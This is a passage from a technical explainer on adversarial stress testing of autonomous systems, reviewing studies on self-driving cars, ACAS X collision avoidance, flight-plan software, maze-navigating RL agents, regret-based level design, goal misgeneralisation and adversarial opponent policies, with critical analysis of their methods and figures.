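The ranking in the table depends on the assumption that a pedestrian who has just accelerated is no more likely than anyone else to accelerate again. Suppose instead that pedestrians tend to keep accelerating, so that an acceleration is followed by either another in the same direction or a steady step, each with probability 0.5. Three accelerations in a row are then 50 times as probable as two separate ones, and AST would return the path with three, even though the car, the street and the collisions haven't changed.

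The result of a search is only as good as its disturbance model. That model usually comes from expert judgement or from data about ordinary operation, which contains little of the unusual behaviour that matters most. Some testers do not try to measure the disturbances. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), for instance, treats its model of sensor noise as an upper bound.

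A likely failure may also do little harm. The standard reward gives the same bonus for a bump at walking pace as for a fatal crash, and after finding a failure, the search only looks for more probable paths. To distinguish crashes by severity, the tester has to change the failure set or the reward.

### Tree search

The first AST studies used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of the disturbance sequences it has tried. Each run starts at the root and moves down the tree, at each node $s$ choosing the disturbance $x$ with the highest value of

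$$Q(s, x) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s, x)}}$$

Here $Q(s,x)$ is the average score from that point on, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the node, $N(s,x)$ is the number of times the search has tried $x$ there, and $c$ controls how much the search explores. The square root is large for disturbances that the search has rarely tried. When the run leaves the tree, the search adds a node, finishes the run with random disturbances, and uses the total score to update the averages for the nodes it passed through.

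Lee and colleagues had to test a compiled program whose internal state was hidden, so their search chooses seeds for the simulator's random number generator instead of choosing disturbances directly. Each seed determines the disturbance at one step. The same list of seeds always produces the same run, so the list can serve as the state, and the search can return to any earlier point by replaying the seeds from the start. The simulator needs only a reset, a way to set the seed, and the usual report after each step. That report must include the probability of each disturbance, so the tester may need access to the internals of the environment model even though the system under test remains a black box.

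Neighbouring seeds can produce unrelated results. If seed 17 produces a promising swerve, seed 18 may produce something completely different, so the search can't improve the swerve by changing the seed slightly. One seed also sets everything that happens at a step, so the search can't change one pedestrian's move without redrawing the other pedestrian's move and the sensor noise.

There are also far too many seeds to try each one several times. The search therefore adds a new seed at a node only while the number already tried there is below $kN(s)^\alpha$. With the settings Lee and colleagues used ($k$ = 0.5 and $\alpha$ = 0.85), the root can have about 320 seeds after 2,000 runs, an average of six visits each. In a 50-step run, the tree mostly guides the early steps, and the search picks much of the rest at random.

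### Deep reinforcement learning

A neural network can make small adjustments to a disturbance because it outputs the disturbance directly and similar inputs give similar outputs. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) compared a network with tree search at a simulated crosswalk. The car follows a version of the intelligent driver model that stops for pedestrians in the road but ignores those who have not yet entered it. At each step, the adversary sets each pedestrian's acceleration and adds errors to the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity.

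They counted calls to the simulator's step function. For tree search, they multiplied the average number of calls before a run found a collision by 100, to represent the effort needed for confidence in the result. The table also gives the unmultiplied average.

| Pedestrians at the start | Tree search, calls as reported | Tree search, calls per run | Network, calls | Tree search, score | Network, score |
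|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, 2 m from lane centre | 491 million | 4.9 million | 800,000 | −131 | −62 |
| One, 4 m from lane centre | 1.85 million | 18,500 | 800,000 | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two, on opposite sides | 1.61 billion | 16.1 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

Koren and colleagues conclude that the network needs less than 1% of the calls that tree search needs, but in their own results it needed 43% when the pedestrian started 4 m away. In that scene the pedestrian walks into the car's path with almost no interference, and a single run of tree search found a collision with about one forty-third of the network's calls. In the other two scenes, the network used fewer calls than even a single run of tree search. A tester who wants any collision in an easy scene may therefore do better with tree search, while the network is better for a hard scene or a high score.

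Koren and colleagues replaced the log-probability with $-\log(1 + M)$, where $M$ is the disturbance's distance from the average disturbance in standard deviations, so a path with a higher score is not always more probable. Under the normal distribution they assume, four pushes of one standard deviation each are about 400 times as probable as a single push of four standard deviations. But the single push scores $-1.61$ and the four small ones total $-2.77$, so the less probable path scores higher.

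Much of the network's advantage came from sensor noise. Zero error is the most probable value at every step, and the network learned to add almost none. Tree search draws its noise at random, so it could not do the same. With the noise removed, tree search's scores improve to −71, −15 and −104, which are still worse than the network's. But real sensors are noisy at every step, so a path with no noise is not typical, even though it is the most likely single path. Similarly, the pedestrian's most likely path over 100 steps has no accelerations, but it occurs less than 2% of the time, and the pedestrian accelerates four times on average. The most likely failure can be just as unrepresentative of the failures that will happen in use.

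The network also takes the relative positions and velocities of the car and pedestrians as input, so the tester has to extract these from the simulator. The network has to be retrained for every starting position. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) calls these major problems and presents a revised solver that handles crosswalk scenarios the earlier one could not.

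### Searches that go back and branch

Miss distance guides both tree search and the network, but a tester can't always define a useful distance measure. Without one, the strong penalty in the pedestrian example becomes a flat 100 points. The steady walk then scores −100.41 and the near miss −104.97. Until the adversary causes its first collision, it learns from every run to accelerate less, which takes it further from a collision.

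*Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) addresses this with Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for games in which rewards are rare. Go-Explore archives the different situations it reaches and repeatedly returns to one of them to explore further, so it doesn't lose a promising position just because the rewards so far were poor. Without any distance measure, it found failures in a scene with a car and a crossing pedestrian where other reinforcement learning methods found none. The simulator must be able to restore a saved state or replay a run exactly. The search also needs a rule for which situations count as different. A rule that is too fine fills the archive with near-copies, while one that is too coarse may cause the search to discard a situation that leads to a crash because it looks like a duplicate.

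A *rapidly exploring random tree* (RRT), which comes from robot path planning, also branches from the middle of earlier runs, but it doesn't learn from rewards. It picks a random target point, finds the state in its tree closest to the target and extends the tree from there. States on the edge of unexplored territory are closest to many targets, so the tree spreads outwards quickly.

*Stress Testing Autonomous Racing Overtake Maneuvers with RRT* (Bak, Betz and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to two simulated race cars that run the same planner, the software that chooses each car's path. The opponent starts in front, and each second the adversary makes it drive 20% faster or slower than its planner intends. The search describes each state only by how far round the track the car under test has driven and how far ahead the opponent is. It picks random target states in which the cars are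 within 5% of a lap of each other, where overtaking is likely. For each target, it restores the closest saved state, simulates one second with each speed change and adds both results to the tree.

The baseline was a random search that varied the opponent's speed and went back to the start line after each crash or completed lap. Each method had 2,000 seconds of simulated time, and the table shows averages over ten repeats. Bak and colleagues grouped crashes by their position on the track so that repeated crashes in the same corner would not count as separate discoveries.

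| Planner | Crashes, random | Crashes, RRT | Distinct crashes, random | Distinct crashes, RRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane switcher | 83.4 | 254.0 | 27.9 | 30.7 |
| Gap follower | 65.6 | 176.8 | 26.4 | 46.9 |
| Disparity extender | 73.4 | 342.5 | 12.4 | 26.8 |
| Frenet planner | 201.4 | 423.3 | 23.3 | 69.3 |
| Graph planner | 23.8 | 33.5 | 4.5 | 6.2 |

Counting only distinct crashes shrinks the tree search's advantage for three of the five planners. For the lane switcher, the tree search found three times as many crashes as the random search but only 10% more distinct ones. The advantage hardly changes for the graph planner, and it grows for the Frenet planner, from about twice as many crashes to three times as many distinct ones. The tree search did best late in the lap, where random runs seldom arrived with the cars still close together. With the Frenet planner, it found 219 crashes in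 the second half of the track, while the random search found two. Some of this gain probably comes from resuming from saved states, which the random search couldn't do, rather than from how an RRT chooses where to branch. A random search that could also resume would have been a fairer comparison. The results also don't show which planner is best, because the planners that crashed least completed the fewest overtakes.

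A rapidly-exploring random tree (RRT) has to measure how close two states are, and Lee and colleagues note that there is no obvious way to do this when a state mixes many kinds of quantity. Comparing states by only two numbers solves the problem on a racetrack, but the search may then miss crashes that depend on something else, such as a car's sideways position. Bak and colleagues' method has no likelihood term, so it is a form of falsification, though this matters little if both speed changes are equally likely.

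### Near collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues, who were part of the team validating ACAS X, tested prototypes in simulated encounters where every aircraft carried the system. They drew starting positions from a statistical model of United States radar data in a way that made a near collision likely. They counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The simulated pilots obeyed the system's first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three, and the adversary controlled how they flew the rest of the time.

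With two aircraft, tree search ran 2,000 times from each of 100 starting positions and found a near collision from 18 of them. With three aircraft and 1,000 runs from each start, it found one from 25 of 100. Both the starting positions and the pilots' behaviour favoured failure, so these figures are not failure rates. The search may also have missed near collisions from the remaining starts, so those starts are not known to be safe. Lee and colleagues also compared tree search with direct random sampling, giving each the same computing time on a laptop. Random sampling found no near collisions at any of the time limits they tried, while tree search found more as the limit increased.

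In several failures, the two aircraft crossed in altitude after the system told a pilot to climb but before the pilot reacted, so the climb began from below the other aircraft. With three aircraft, the search found a fault in how the systems coordinate. The systems exchange messages in pairs, and in rare cases all three aircraft received conflicting messages and flew at the same climb rate, so they drew closer without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of the fault and were working on it.

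Other failures are more informative about the disturbance model. In some, two aircraft were about to pass safely when one suddenly accelerated vertically towards the other. Lee and colleagues believe such accelerations are even rarer in reality than their model predicts. The real system warns pilots about nearby traffic well before its first instruction, and the simulator did not model the effect of those warnings.

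A tiny probability density does not mean that a failure path is a negligible risk. One of the altitude crossings has a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, but fifty ordinary steps with a density of 0.45 each would multiply to about the same number. Lee and colleagues treat the density as a rough measure of how likely an encounter is. Lipkis and Agogino, in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, argue that it is meaningless even for comparing failures, because it describes a single exact path and ignores the similar paths around it. They are right about the absolute number, but density is still useful for ranking failures when the paths start from the same position and have similar surroundings. A broad group of slightly less likely failures can easily matter more than one isolated failure with a higher density, so the total probability of failure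 needs a separate calculation.

### Failures that another system avoids

A developer replacing an old system often wants to know what the new one does worse. *Differential stress testing* searches for scenarios in which the system under test fails and a baseline system does not. Lee and colleagues run two copies of the simulator with the same seeds, one containing each system. The reward is

$$R = \underbrace{R_E\,\mathbb{1}_1 - d_1(1-\mathbb{1}_1)}_{\text{system under test}} - \underbrace{\left[R_E\,\mathbb{1}_2 - d_2(1-\mathbb{1}_2)\right]}_{\text{baseline}} + \sum_t \left(\log p_{1,t} + \log p_{2,t}\right)$$

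written here as the total for a whole run. $\mathbb{1}_1$ is 1 if the system under test fails and 0 otherwise, $\mathbb{1}_2$ is the same for the baseline, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are their miss distances. A failure by the baseline cancels the bonus for a failure by the system under test.

Suppose the pedestrian path with two accelerations hits both a new car and an old one, while the path with three hits the new car but misses the old one by 2 m. Under the strong penalty, the two collisions on the first path cancel, so it scores 2 × (−9.54) = −19.07. The second path scores 120 − 2 × 14.10 = 91.80. Ordinary AST would return the collision with two accelerations because it is more likely. The differential search returns the collision with three, where the new car does worse than the old one.

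The two runs can stop matching once the systems give their pilots different instructions, because the aircraft are then in different places and the same seed can produce different disturbances. A difference in outcome may then come partly from what the pilots did next.

Lee and colleagues compared a later ACAS X prototype with TCAS, the system it was designed to replace. They searched from 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best paths from each. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 led to a near collision under ACAS X but not under TCAS. When they swapped the two systems' roles in the search, they found 39 paths with the opposite result. They found it reassuring that these results agreed with conventional simulations, in which ACAS X reduced the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54%.

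The path counts only weakly support that conclusion. Even if all 67 paths were independent, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about a fifth of the time, and paths from the same starting position are often nearly identical. A better comparison is the number of starting positions that led to failures, which was 10 for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 5% of the time.

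The scenarios were probably more useful to the developers than the totals. ACAS X tends to alert later than TCAS, which reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time to react when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. TCAS sometimes reversed its instructions as the aircraft crossed in altitude, which sent them back towards each other. RTCA, an aviation standards body, accepted ACAS X in September 2018, and Lee and colleagues report that their results contributed to the case for certifying it.

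### Errors in flight plans

*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tested software that turns a list of waypoints into a detailed flight path. The adversary chose the waypoints and winds for flights from San Francisco to Los Angeles. A failure occurred when the software's length for a turn differed by more than 10 feet from the length implied by the turn's angle and radius. The software needs a complete flight plan before it produces any output, so the search scored each plan only at the end. Each method tested 5,000 plans.

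| Method | Failures | First failure at plan |
|---|---|---|
| AST with tree search | 4,394 | 61 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 |
| Random sampling from the disturbance model | 5 | 128 |
| Routes from a navigation database | 0 | none |

The cross-entropy method repeatedly shifts its sampling towards the plans that came closest to failure. Moss and colleagues started it with waypoints about 1 nautical mile apart, although the disturbance model averages 50, so it began with very improbable plans. They also report that AST's failures were about ten times as likely as those from random sampling. But their printed formula divides one log-probability by another, and for probabilities below 1 a larger ratio would mean a less likely failure. The claim is hard to assess without knowing how they computed the number.

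They also changed the reward so that it counts severity:

$$R = \begin{cases} 100\,(\log p - d) & \text{if the plan causes a failure} \\ \log p - d & \text{if it does not} \end{cases} \qquad d = 100 \log\frac{10 \text{ feet}}{\text{largest error in feet}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the plan, and $d$ is negative for a failure. This reward addresses the objection that a likely failure may be harmless, but it makes the search favour large errors much more strongly than likely ones. Doubling the error adds as much to the reward as making the plan 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as probable. The multiplier can also make a failure score worse than a plan with no failure. If a plan has a log-probability of −60 and its error is barely above the threshold, the term in brackets is still close to −60, and multiplying it by 100 gives a far worse score than many plans with no failure would get.

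Many of the 4,394 failures have the same trigger, a pair of consecutive waypoints in almost the same place. Others differ only slightly from one another because the search keeps returning to what worked. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) had already reported this repetition in tests of self-driving cars, along with a tendency to find crashes that no car could have avoided. Lipkis and Agogino attribute the repetition to the search's goal, since with enough training all the highest-scoring paths will be small variations on the best one. The repeated trigger in the flight plans was a real software error, but none of the 5,000 routes sampled from the navigation database set it off.

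## Searching over starting positions and layouts

In the flight-plan tests, the adversary made all its choices before the software produced any output. An adversary can test an agent the same way, by choosing the starting positions, the walls, the goal or other settings and then leaving the run alone. The tester only needs to set up the simulator and see how each run ends. But the adversary can't react to the agent, so this kind of search is better at finding a bend that is too sharp for the car than a failure that depends on timing, such as when a pedestrian steps out just as the car speeds up.

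Two agents on an open 10×10 grid can start in 10,000 ways, and a tester can try every one. If each cell can also be a wall, there are 2¹⁰⁰ layouts, or about 10³⁰, so the tester needs a way to tell which are worth running.

### Learning from an agent's weaker versions

Chance events still occur during a run, so the same start can end in failure one time and success the next. The useful quantity is the probability of failure from each starting condition $x$:

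$$f_*(x) = P(\text{failure} \mid \text{the run starts at } x)$$

A tester who knew $f_*$ would find a failure fastest by starting every run at the $x$ where $f_*$ is highest. A neural network can learn an approximation $f$ from past runs, but only if enough of them ended in failure. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 runs. They estimated that a predictor trained on that agent alone would need well over 300,000 runs, more than were used to train the agent.

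Uesato and colleagues trained the failure predictor on earlier versions of the agent because those fell more often than the final version. For each training run, they recorded the starting condition, how far training had progressed, how much random exploration the agent was using, and whether it failed. The network learned to predict failure from the first three. They left out data from the start of training, when the agent failed very often.

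Data from weaker versions of an agent can help a network predict which starts are most likely to make the finished agent fail. Suppose version $\theta$ of the agent fails from start $x$ with probability $g(x)\,h(\theta)$, where $g$ measures how hard the start is and $h$ measures how weak the version is. A version that fails 100 times as often provides 100 times as many examples of failure from which to learn $g$. The network may badly misjudge $h$ for the finished agent, but this error multiplies every prediction for that agent by the same factor, so the same starts still rank highest.

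To search for a failure, Uesato and colleagues drew $n$ starts $X_1, \dots, X_n$ from the distribution in ordinary operation and ran the agent only from

$$x = \arg\max_{X_1,\dots,X_n} f(X_i)$$

They repeated this with a fresh sample until the agent failed. Evaluating the network takes far less time than running the agent, so $n$ can be large; they used 1,000 for driving and 10,000 for the humanoid. Drawing a fresh sample each time also keeps the search from getting stuck on one start that the predictor wrongly rates as dangerous.

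In the driving tests, a car raced alone in TORCS, a racing simulator, and any collision with a wall was a failure. The starting condition was the track's shape, described by 12 numbers. The humanoid started in a given pose and had to stay standing. It failed if its head dropped below 0.7 m. The starting poses came from successful runs by another trained agent, so at least one agent had stayed upright from each of them.

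The table shows the average number of runs each method needed to find a failure. Each entry is the median across five agents, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

| Test | Random starts | Starts that caused failures in training | Starts chosen with the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | No failures found | 5 (3–11) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) | 33 (19–56) |

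The median saving in runs was 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. The saving in computing time was smaller because the predictor takes time to train. Including that time, finding a failure took about six minutes instead of 2.7 hours for driving (a 27-fold saving), and 76 minutes instead of 77 hours for the humanoid (61-fold). The saving in runs matters more if each run needs a physical robot and someone to watch it.

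Replaying failures from training is much simpler and helped find failures in most of the five humanoids. It found none in one of them, since an agent can learn to handle the exact starts it failed from during training and still fail from others. In driving, the training tracks were deliberately harder than the test tracks, so few of the recorded failures could occur in the test.

Uesato and colleagues did not compare their method with the cross-entropy method or similar optimisers, arguing that these need a graded score and their own signal recorded only failure or success. But the humanoid's lowest head height and the car's distance from the wall were natural graded scores. Their method is clearly more efficient than random testing, but it is unknown whether it is more efficient than a good conventional search.

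### Estimating the failure rate

The same predictor can help estimate the failure rate by importance sampling, because it shows which starts the sampling distribution $q$ should favour:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p_X(X_t)}{q(X_t)}\, C_t, \qquad q(x) = \frac{p_X(x)\sqrt{f(x)}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sqrt{f(X)}\right]}$$

Here $p_X$ is the distribution of starts in ordinary operation, $T$ is the number of runs, and $C_t$ is 1 if run $t$ fails and 0 otherwise. The tester draws starts from $p_X$ and accepts each with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, stopping at the first one accepted. The average in the denominator requires only the network, so the tester can compute it from a very large number of starts without running the agent.

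Weighting starts by the square root of $f$ gives the most precise estimate when $f$ is accurate. Suppose 1% of starts are hard, with a failure probability of 0.25, and the rest are easy, with a failure probability of 0.0001. The overall failure rate is about 0.26%. Random testing puts 1% of its runs on hard starts. The square-root rule puts 34% there and needs about a twelfth as many runs for the same precision. Weighting by $f$ would put 96% there but need exactly as many runs as random testing, because it leaves so few runs for easy starts that each failure among them has to count as 26.

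Uesato and colleagues counted how many runs each method needed to have a 95% chance of estimating the failure rate within a factor of three. For driving, guided testing needed 750 runs and random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, guided testing needed 15,000 and random testing needed 510,000. These reductions, about 14-fold and 34-fold, are much smaller than those for finding one failure, because estimating the rate requires accounting for all the ways the agent fails.

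The estimates were also used to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in training. Random testing left 36 versions tied with no failures. Choosing by the guided estimates gave a version more than three times as reliable as random testing would be expected to give. Reliability rose and fell during training, so taking the last version would have been a poor choice.

### When the finished agent fails differently

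This assumes that the finished agent fails in roughly the same situations as its predecessors. Suppose it has a new weakness and now fails a quarter of the time from 1% of starts. The predictor's training data contains no such failures, and it gives these starts a failure probability of one in a million and all others one in 10,000. Under the square-root rule, only about 0.1% of runs will begin from the dangerous starts. In 750 runs, the tester has an 83% chance of seeing no failure from them, compared with 15% in random testing. The estimate will usually be far too low, and the results will not reveal the error.

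Some features of the method reduce this danger. A predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate the risk, which is the safer mistake. For the humanoid, Uesato and colleagues used a network that gives higher failure probabilities to starts unlike any in its training data, but this doesn't help if the new weakness appears in familiar situations. They also suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones and trusting the random estimate if the random tests find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing. In the example, 750 random runs would produce only about two failures, so a tester might still rely on the incorrect guided estimate.

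They measured their own agents' true failure rates with 5 million random driving runs and 20 million random humanoid runs, so they would have noticed if the predictor had missed most of the failures. A factor of three is a loose standard, because an estimate that missed half the failures could still meet it, but they report that guided testing also beat random testing at tighter tolerances.

The method also requires records from the agent's training. A developer has these, but an outside organization that receives only the finished agent may not.

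### Simple mazes that defeat good navigators

Uesato and colleagues drew their candidates from ordinary operation, so they were unlikely to find situations that almost never arise there. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues searched for such situations by changing the structure of mazes. Their agents navigated in 3D from a first-person view and had reached human-level performance on average.

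*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes a search that directly minimised the agent's expected reward using derivative-free optimisation. Such methods need only the agent's scores. They run the agent on a layout and use its score to decide which layouts to try next.

The search found mazes in which the agents completely failed to find the goal. Many of these mazes were surprisingly simple, and Kohli and colleagues report that the agents still failed with high probability after many walls were removed. Removing walls is a useful check because it can't make a reachable goal harder to reach, so the difficulty of the maze can't explain the failure. The simpler maze also gives a developer less to examine when looking for the cause.

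Ruderman and colleagues found that the failures carried over to other agents, including some with significantly different architectures. The cause is therefore more likely to be something the agents share, such as the mazes they trained on, than a quirk of one network. A tester can also search for mazes that cause failures using an agent that needs little compute, then try those mazes on an agent that needs more.

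Random sampling almost never produces mazes this bad, so they add very little to the failure rate while the agent stays in mazes from the same generator. They could matter a great deal if the agent moves to buildings that weren't randomly generated.

### Building levels that another agent can solve

If an adversary can put walls anywhere, the easiest way to minimise the agent's reward is to wall off the goal. The agent then fails, but so would any other. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed that the adversary maximise *regret* instead, meaning the gap between the best score anyone could get in a level and the score the agent gets:

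$$\text{Regret}(\pi, \theta) = \max_{\pi'} U_\theta(\pi') - U_\theta(\pi)$$

Here $\theta$ is now the layout of the level, $\pi$ is the agent's policy, and $U_\theta$ is the total reward in that level. Consider two mazes:

| Maze | Best possible score | Agent's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goal reachable by a long detour | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

An adversary that minimises the agent's score can choose a maze that no agent can solve. An adversary that maximises regret, the gap between the best possible score and the agent's score, gains nothing from such a maze because the regret is zero. It instead favours mazes that can be solved but in which the agent does badly.

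The best possible score on a level is usually unknown, so Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second agent. Their method, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), calls this agent the antagonist and the agent they want to train the protagonist. Both play the same levels. An adversary builds each level by placing the starting position, then the goal, then one obstacle at a time. The adversary and the antagonist both receive the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's as their reward, and the protagonist learns to reduce this difference.

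If faster solutions score higher, the adversary gets the most reward from the easiest maze that the antagonist solves and the protagonist doesn't. The mazes therefore start simple and become harder as the protagonist improves. An adversary that only minimises the protagonist's score isn't rewarded for starting with mazes the protagonist can learn from.

Choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case regret also guarantees success in every solvable level, provided some policy can achieve this and the gap between success and failure scores is larger than the spread within each. Suppose successes score between 0.8 and 1 and failures between 0 and 0.1. A policy that succeeds in every solvable level never has a regret above 0.2. Any policy that fails in a solvable level has a regret of at least 0.7 there, so it can't have the smallest worst-case regret. Dennis and colleagues prove the general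 result. They also prove that PAIRED produces such a policy if the protagonist reaches an equilibrium with the other two agents, but training several agents together doesn't always lead to an equilibrium.

The trained agents attempted hand-designed mazes they had never seen. PAIRED's protagonists solved a labyrinth in 40% of attempts and a harder maze in 18%. Agents trained against a score-minimising adversary solved them in 10% and 0% of attempts, and agents trained on random layouts solved neither. Each figure comes from 50 attempts, so 18% is nine successes. The ranking is fairly clear in the labyrinth, but even the best agents usually failed.

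PAIRED is a training method, but a tester can adapt it by fixing the protagonist as the system under test and training only the adversary and the antagonist. If the antagonist solves a level where the system under test fails, the level is solvable. (In a small grid, a planner can check this directly.) But if a solvable level is too hard for both agents, they both score zero and the estimated regret is zero, just as in a level with no solution. The search will therefore overlook failures that only a better antagonist could expose.

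Luck can also produce false alarms. To reduce noise, Dennis and colleagues compare the antagonist's best run in a level with the protagonist's average. Suppose a level depends so much on chance that no agent can reach the goal more than half the time, and both agents succeed at that rate. If each agent gets four runs and scores 1 for reaching the goal, the antagonist's best score will average 0.94 and the protagonist's mean score will average 0.5. The estimated regret will therefore average 0.44, although the true regret is zero.

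Later methods estimate regret without the antagonist. Robust prioritised level replay, from 2021, draws random levels and stores those with the highest estimated regret for further training. ACCEL, from 2022, also makes small random edits to stored levels and keeps the edited versions with high estimated regret. Both can estimate regret as the agent's highest score so far in a level minus its current average score there.

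These methods vary the level but keep the task fixed. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) introduces ATLAS, which designs the task and the level together to train agents that have to follow different instructions in different levels. Pairing tasks and levels at random often produces impossible combinations, such as an instruction to fetch a key in a level that has none.

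### Agents that learned the wrong goal

An agent can navigate well and still pursue the wrong goal, a failure called *goal misgeneralisation*. Suppose a mouse trains in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. It may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese, and its training score will be almost the same either way. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies whether an adversary that maximises regret can find the mazes that expose this mistake, so that training on them corrects it.

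Let $\alpha$ be the share of training mazes in which reaching the cheese and reaching the corner call for different behaviour, and let scores run from 0 to 1. A mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 1 point in each of these mazes and nothing in the others, so its average score is within $\alpha$ of the best possible. If $\alpha$ is 1 in 1,000, the mouse loses at most 0.001 on average, and training that ends that close to the optimum could easily produce such a mouse. Suppose that in deployment the two goals call for different behaviour in 90% of mazes, and that the mouse loses more than 0.5 in each of them by ignoring the cheese. Its average loss is then more than 0.45.

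A single maze with reachable cheese away from the corner gives the corner-seeking mouse a high maximum regret, however rare such mazes are. If an agent's regret is at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, its average score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on any mixture of those levels. Maximising the worst-case score doesn't rule out corner-seeking, because if one maze is unsolvable, every mouse has a worst score of zero and the corner-seeker ties with the cheese-seeker.

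The guarantee follows almost directly from the definition of regret, but finding the levels is the hard part. The guarantee also requires that the revealing levels be available in training and have correct rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may well be wrong in such unusual cases.

They tested the idea in three grid worlds, where the share of revealing levels ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten. The last column shows roughly how common these levels had to be before agents trained on random levels learned the right goal.

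| Grid world | Ordinary levels | Revealing levels | Share needed with random levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese elsewhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

When revealing levels were rarer, agents trained on random levels scored poorly on the true goal in those levels but well on the wrong one. They could still find their way, so a lack of skill doesn't explain the failure. In the keys world, they kept collecting keys after they had enough to open the chests.

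Regret-based training usually did better. With cheese in the corner, every regret-based version learned the right goal when 1% of levels were revealing. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three worlds at every nonzero share of revealing levels tested. But computing exact regret requires knowing the best possible score in each level. A graph algorithm can find that score in a small grid, but there is usually no way to find it for a realistic task.

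ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than random levels in the keys world. Suppose each chest is worth a point and the agent has never opened more than one of the three chests in a revealing level. If it still opens one, its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret is 2. In an ordinary level, its three keys can open at most three chests. If it once opened all three and now averages two, its estimated regret is 1. The adversary will therefore keep the ordinary level and discard the revealing one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think ACCEL's greater freedom to change levels worsened the effect of these errors.

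When the random supply contained no revealing levels, level replay could never find one. ACCEL could find one only if its edits could turn an ordinary level into a revealing one, for instance by moving the cheese. The edits used in the main experiments could not do this. A tester who limits an adversary to small, realistic changes can rule out the failures the search is meant to find.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested trained agents in one maze, keeping the mouse's starting point fixed and moving the cheese through 122 positions. A map of the scores shows where each agent failed, and agents from the more advanced training methods succeeded over a larger part of the maze. Each map shows only one of the eight agents they trained per setting, so another agent trained the same way might fail in other places.

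## Opponents trained to beat the agent

An adversary that plays as a second agent can respond to what the agent under test does, unlike one that only sets the layout. It has its own body or pieces and makes only moves that the rules allow. It can't add noise to the other agent's sensors or move a wall, so it affects that agent only through what it does in their shared world. The decision rule that such an opponent learns is called an *adversarial policy*.

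To train an opponent, the tester first freezes the system under test, which much of this literature calls the victim. As in the corridor example, this turns the two-player game into an ordinary MDP for the opponent. The opponent then plays many games, receiving a reward when the system fails and often a penalty when it doesn't, and a learning algorithm adjusts its policy. Finally, the tester stops the opponent's learning and runs it against agents it didn't train against, to see whether they share the weakness. The reward usually doesn't account for how probable the opponent's moves are, so the opponent can make any move the rules of the game allow.

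### A chase on a 6×6 grid

*On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods* (Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) puts a Q-learning agent on a 6×6 grid with a moving opponent. The agent starts in the top-left corner and has 100 steps to reach the bottom-right corner. It loses 1 point per step, gains 100 for reaching the goal and loses 100 for a collision, which ends the run. The opponent gets 100 points for a collision and nothing otherwise.

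Two of the opponents patrol a fixed path of three or five cells near the goal, and a third uses Q-learning. The table shows the collision rates after 2,000 training runs, averaged over 50 repeats.

| Opponent | Agent can't see neighbouring cells | Agent sees neighbouring cells |
|---|---|---|
| Five-cell patrol | 20% | 0% |
| Three-cell patrol | 40% | 7% |
| Learning opponent | 86% | 41% |

The shorter patrol probably causes more collisions because it spends more time at the two cells next to the goal. The learning opponent starts in the same corner as the agent, so it can end a run at once by guessing the agent's first move. Some of the 86% may be due to this starting position.

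In this study, the agent and its opponent learn together, so the rates apply to both as they were when training stopped. A new opponent trained against the finished agent might do better.

Nouwou Mindom and colleagues then tried three defences against the learning opponent. Two add a bonus to the agent's reward, and the third makes the agent take its second-best move whenever its best one leads into the opponent. The last column shows each agent's total reward divided by its 2,000 training runs.

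| Defence | Collision rate | Agent's average reward per run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | −104 |
| Bonus for cells with few past collisions | 30% | −63 |
| Bonus that depends on distance to the goal | 5% | +23 |
| Second-best move when the opponent is in the way | 0% | −100 |

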